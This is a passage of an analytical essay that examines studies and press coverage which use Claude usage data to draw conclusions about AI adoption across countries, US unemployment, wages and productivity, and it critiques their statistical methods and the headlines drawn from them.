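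Other evidence supports the first half of the headline. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. Nearly 70% of the world's AI users still live in developing countries, because far more people live there. Rich countries do seem to use more AI per person, but the UNDP figures are better evidence for this than Claude's because they aren't limited to one company's product.

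### Does income explain Claude use?

In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) also challenged Anthropic's statement that GDP per person explains uneven adoption well. Strauss divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income and calculated each group's elasticity, the percentage difference in Claude use per person that goes with a 1% difference in GDP per person.

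| Countries | Number | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 114 | 0.69 |
| Low-income | 38 | 0.76 |
| Middle-income | 38 | 0.44 |
| High-income | 38 | 0.63 |

In the middle group, income explained only about 17% of the variation in Claude use once Strauss removed the Seychelles, an extreme outlier. Strauss took this as evidence that income is a weak predictor there. (Strauss also faulted Anthropic for keeping the Seychelles in, but a footnote in Anthropic's report says that it excluded the islands from all geographic analyses because of abusive traffic.)

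Most of the drop in explained variation probably comes from splitting the countries into groups. GDP per person in the middle group runs from $9,273 in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland, a much narrower range than in the full sample. Income can therefore explain less of the variation within the group, while language, internet access and the popularity of ChatGPT vary as much as before.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. The pooled elasticity and its confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.77, imply that income explains about 70% of the variation in Claude use across all 114 countries. If countries are spread evenly along a logarithmic income scale, the middle third contains only a ninth of the variation in income. Out of every 100 units of variation in Claude use, the 70 explained by income shrink to about 8, while the other 30 remain. Within the middle third, income then explains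 8 units out of 38, or about 21%, which is slightly more than Strauss's 17%, even though the elasticity hasn't changed.

The elasticity of 0.44 is better evidence because a narrower range of incomes doesn't by itself lower it, though it does make the estimate less precise. With so few countries and only 17% of the variation explained, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which includes the pooled figure of 0.69. Strauss notes that Anthropic's own interval excludes 0.44, but that interval is for the average relationship across all countries, and individual groups can fall outside it. Strauss also found almost the same elasticity in Anthropic's previous dataset, but this adds only modest support because the two datasets cover largely the same countries. Income may matter less in middle-income countries, but the data are also consistent with a single relationship across all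 countries.

Strauss's project page goes further and concludes that middle-income countries are "adopting AI beyond what their income predicts". A lower elasticity can't show that, because it measures how steeply Claude use rises with income within the group, not whether the group's overall use is higher than expected.

The conclusion also treats Claude use as "AI adoption", the substitution that Strauss criticized in the Financial Times. On that basis, the page suggests that education and infrastructure may be driving AI adoption in countries such as Brazil and Mexico, and that there is reason to expect adoption to converge across countries. Yet in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, Strauss found that the median score grew 14% in middle-income countries between August and November 2025, compared with 26% in high-income ones. Anthropic reported that by February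 2026 the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted Claude use had risen from 45% to 48%.

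## Can Claude data show an effect on employment, wages or output?

To estimate AI's effect on jobs or pay, researchers have to combine the Economic Index with data on workers. Two Anthropic economists did this in March 2026 and found little sign of job losses.

### Observed exposure

In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) gave each occupation a score called observed exposure. They started with theoretical exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work a language model could in principle speed up. They took this from 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which give a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would also need other software, and 0 otherwise.

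A feasible task counts as covered once it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Automated use of a covered task gets full weight, and augmented use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

Suppose clerks spend 40% of their day entering data, 20% drafting letters and 40% in meetings. Claude's users hand data entry over to it completely, draft letters with it, and never use it for anything like the meetings. The clerks' score is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5, or 50%.

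Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations that scored zero. Computing occupations as a group scored 33%, compared with 94% for theoretical exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory concluded that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. A task that people work on with Claude gets half weight, however often they do it, and a task they do only with ChatGPT gets none.

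### The test for unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory matched these scores to the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of about 60,000 households. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. For example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 5% in the exposed group and from 5% to 6% in the unexposed group, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

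The researchers found that unemployment had risen slightly more among exposed workers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The test could detect only a difference of roughly one percentage point or more. The exposed group is a quarter of the US workforce, about 40 million people, so the test could miss an effect on several hundred thousand of them.

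The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were less reassuring. Their unemployment rate hadn't risen in exposed occupations, but that rate may not include new graduates who can't find work, because many have no previous occupation to report. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also looked at how often young people started new jobs. Young people's entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones, while older workers had no such drop.

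The 14% result was only just statistically significant and came from one of several outcomes tested, which makes a chance result more likely. Some of the young people may also have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to school.

### A "Great Recession for white-collar workers"

Massenkoff and McCrory described two hypothetical cases to explain what their test could detect. In the first, everyone in the most exposed 10% of the workforce loses their job, which raises unemployment in the most exposed quarter from 3% to 43%. In the second, what they called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", it rises from 3% to 6%. They wrote that the test should detect even the smaller increase. They didn't estimate how likely either case was.

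The next day, Fortune ran a headline calling such a recession "absolutely possible". In the article, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Angelo (2026) acknowledged that no such recession had happened and reported that unemployment showed no systematic increase. The paper's method could detect such a recession, but that doesn't make one more likely, and the paper offered no other evidence for the headline.

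Anthropic's name for the hypothetical also exaggerates its size. If unemployment rose three percentage points among a quarter of workers, the national rate would rise by about 0.75 points. In the actual Great Recession, it rose by five.

### Apollo's estimate of lost wages

In July 2026 the investment firm Apollo Global Management used the same scores to study pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) combined the scores with government wage data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed the 11 occupations that scored at least 0.5 as highly exposed. They reported that real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7% lower after ChatGPT's release, and they detected no effect on employment.

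The scores describe what Claude's users ask for, whatever jobs those users have, although Edlich and Slok call them "observed AI adoption" and Fortune (2026) wrote that they measure "what workers are doing with AI". Apollo treats the 11 occupations as exposed from 2023, but Anthropic's first sample dates from December 2024.

The 6.7% refers to the level of pay, not to wage growth. The regression compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022, and it implies that pay in exposed occupations was about 6.5% lower than the trend in other occupations would predict. A 6.7% decline in wage growth would be a much smaller effect. If wages normally grew 3% a year, it would slow that growth only to 2.8%.

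The estimate also changes sharply with the score that counts as high exposure:

| Minimum score | Exposed occupations | Estimated effect on real wages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 35 | −1.9% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7% | No |

The main estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, although Edlich and Slok write that it lies between them. Their appendix also suggests a smaller effect. From 2022 to 2024, real wages fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% in the others, a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

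A likely explanation is that the main regression used the score itself instead of the cutoff. The paper gives an estimate for blue-collar occupations even though none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar, which would be impossible if it had only divided occupations into exposed and unexposed. If the main regression also used the score, 6.7% is the predicted gap between an occupation that scores 0 and one that scores 1, but no occupation scores above 0.75. The predicted gap between the 11 exposed occupations and the average occupation would be about 3%.

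Some of that gap may not be due to AI. If labor shortages after the pandemic raised pay in restaurants and warehouses, office pay would have fallen behind even without AI. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that post-pandemic changes may affect their results.

They also conclude that companies are benefiting from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff, but the data can't show this. Their estimate for employment is a fall of about 6%, almost the same as for wages but less precise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. In a summary on Apollo's website, Slok (2026) went further and wrote that employment levels "remain unchanged".

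### Relative effects and national totals

A comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs misses any effect that is equal in both. If AI put 1% of programmers and 1% of cooks out of work, the difference between their unemployment rates wouldn't change. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that if unemployment rose equally in both groups, they wouldn't attribute the rise to AI.

The two groups also affect each other. If programmers who lose their jobs become waiters, they may push down waiters' wages, which would make the harm to programmers look smaller. The gap between the groups can also exaggerate the harm. If AI makes the economy richer, and wages rise 5% in unexposed jobs but stay flat in exposed ones, the relative effect is about −5%, although nobody's wages fall.

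Edlich and Slok nevertheless multiplied their relative effect by total pay in the exposed occupations and called the result a lower bound on lost labor income. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) repeated the figure, reporting that affected workers "lost out on $28 billion annually". Nearly half of the 5.8 million workers in that calculation are customer service representatives, whose real wages rose 2.6% from 2022 to 2024, more than the average for the 321 occupations.

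The scores are more useful for ranking occupations, because a ranking can be right even when every score is too low. Programmers almost certainly use AI for more of their work than bartenders do, whichever chatbot they choose. The order of occupations in the middle is less certain. In Apollo's data, the Claude scores have a correlation of only 0.55 with a similar measure based on Microsoft's Copilot, so the two often differ. Comparing the top quarter of occupations with those that score zero is therefore safer than splitting occupations at a score of 0.5.

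Official job forecasts give some support to Massenkoff and McCrory's ranking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. Theoretical exposure did not correlate with the projections. But this support is weak, since Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official forecasts added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

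### From time savings to national productivity

Anthropic has also used Claude conversations to estimate how much AI could raise productivity across the US economy. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time needed by about 80%.

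They then added up the gains across all tasks:

Productivity gain = sum of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

Suppose analysts earn half of all wages and spend 10% of their time on reports, which now take one hour instead of five. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the productivity gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.08, or 8%. That is 0.8 percentage points a year over ten years. Tamkin and McCrory did the same calculation for the whole economy and got 1.8 percentage points a year, which would roughly double recent productivity growth.

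The estimate assumes that the entire economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve during that time. Models have improved since the estimate was made, which suggests a larger gain. But other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. It applies the time saved in these conversations to every instance of a task, although people tend to bring Claude the work it does well. It also leaves out time spent checking or correcting the answers after the conversation ends.

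Tamkin and McCrory note that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that AI sometimes slowed people down. If every task took 40% less time instead of 80%, the formula's national estimate would fall by about two thirds, to around 0.6 percentage points a year.

They also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a decent result given that Claude saw only a title and description, but the test didn't cover Claude's estimates of how long people take with AI.

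In January 2026 Anthropic revised the calculation by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate. It also tested what happens when tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest of a job:

| Method | From Claude.ai data | From API data |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

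Bottlenecks matter because the original formula assumes that people spend the time they save on more of the same task, and that the extra output is useful. In the example, faster reports free 8% of the analysts' time, enough to do about 9% more of their usual mix of work. The formula gives 16%, because it counts the additional reports they could produce by spending as much time on reports as before. An analyst whose clients want only one report a month won't gain that much.

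Multiplying the time savings by the success rate may still overstate them, because this counts a failure as saving no time. Someone who spends an hour finding an error in Claude's answer could end up slower than without AI.

The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference to the estimate. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two samples doesn't confirm the original figure.

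Outside forecasts are much lower than Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labor and capital. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put the gain at 0.1 to 0.2 points. Anthropic's original estimate is equivalent to about 1.1 points on this measure, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 after allowing for failures. It is higher partly because it assumes universal adoption.

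Anthropic wrote that its estimate "isn't a prediction of the future". The PYMNTS headline *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* includes the word "could" but omits the conditions behind the estimate.

### Independent evidence on employment

Studies that don't depend on Claude data have also found little effect on overall employment. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how workers are distributed across occupations, which should change if AI is eliminating some kinds of jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* (2025), written by members of the research team, described a broadly stable labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's June 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

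*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reached a similar conclusion with an exposure measure that doesn't use Claude data. It found that since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

There is more evidence of an effect on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, even after accounting for changes at individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. Yale's measure could easily miss such a fall, because young workers are a small part of most occupations.

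Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay, the reverse of Apollo's conclusion. Their evidence on this point is stronger because their payroll records follow individual workers, while Apollo used occupational averages.

It is less clear that AI caused the whole decline. As SIEPR points out, interest rates began rising in March 2022, and two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause by then, since models had improved and more firms were using them.

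Two studies from September 2026 report different findings about recent graduates, but both could be correct. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. *Graduating into Disruption* (US Census Bureau, 2026) found that initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points, and earnings by 13%, among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. A computer science graduate who takes a shop job earns less but isn't unemployed, and losses in a few majors may barely affect the average for all graduates.

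In July 2026 McCrory summarized Anthropic's research in an essay on X. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, though hiring of young people in those occupations had softened over the past year.

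McCrory also pointed out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET. This is weaker evidence than the unemployment data, because employers can cut jobs long before AI can do every task in them. If Claude took over half the work of ten clerks, a firm with no additional work for them could manage with five.

Lichtenberg presented the essay as a rebuttal of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. McCrory expects AI to cause no noticeable rise in unemployment by July 2027, but Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so they could both be right.
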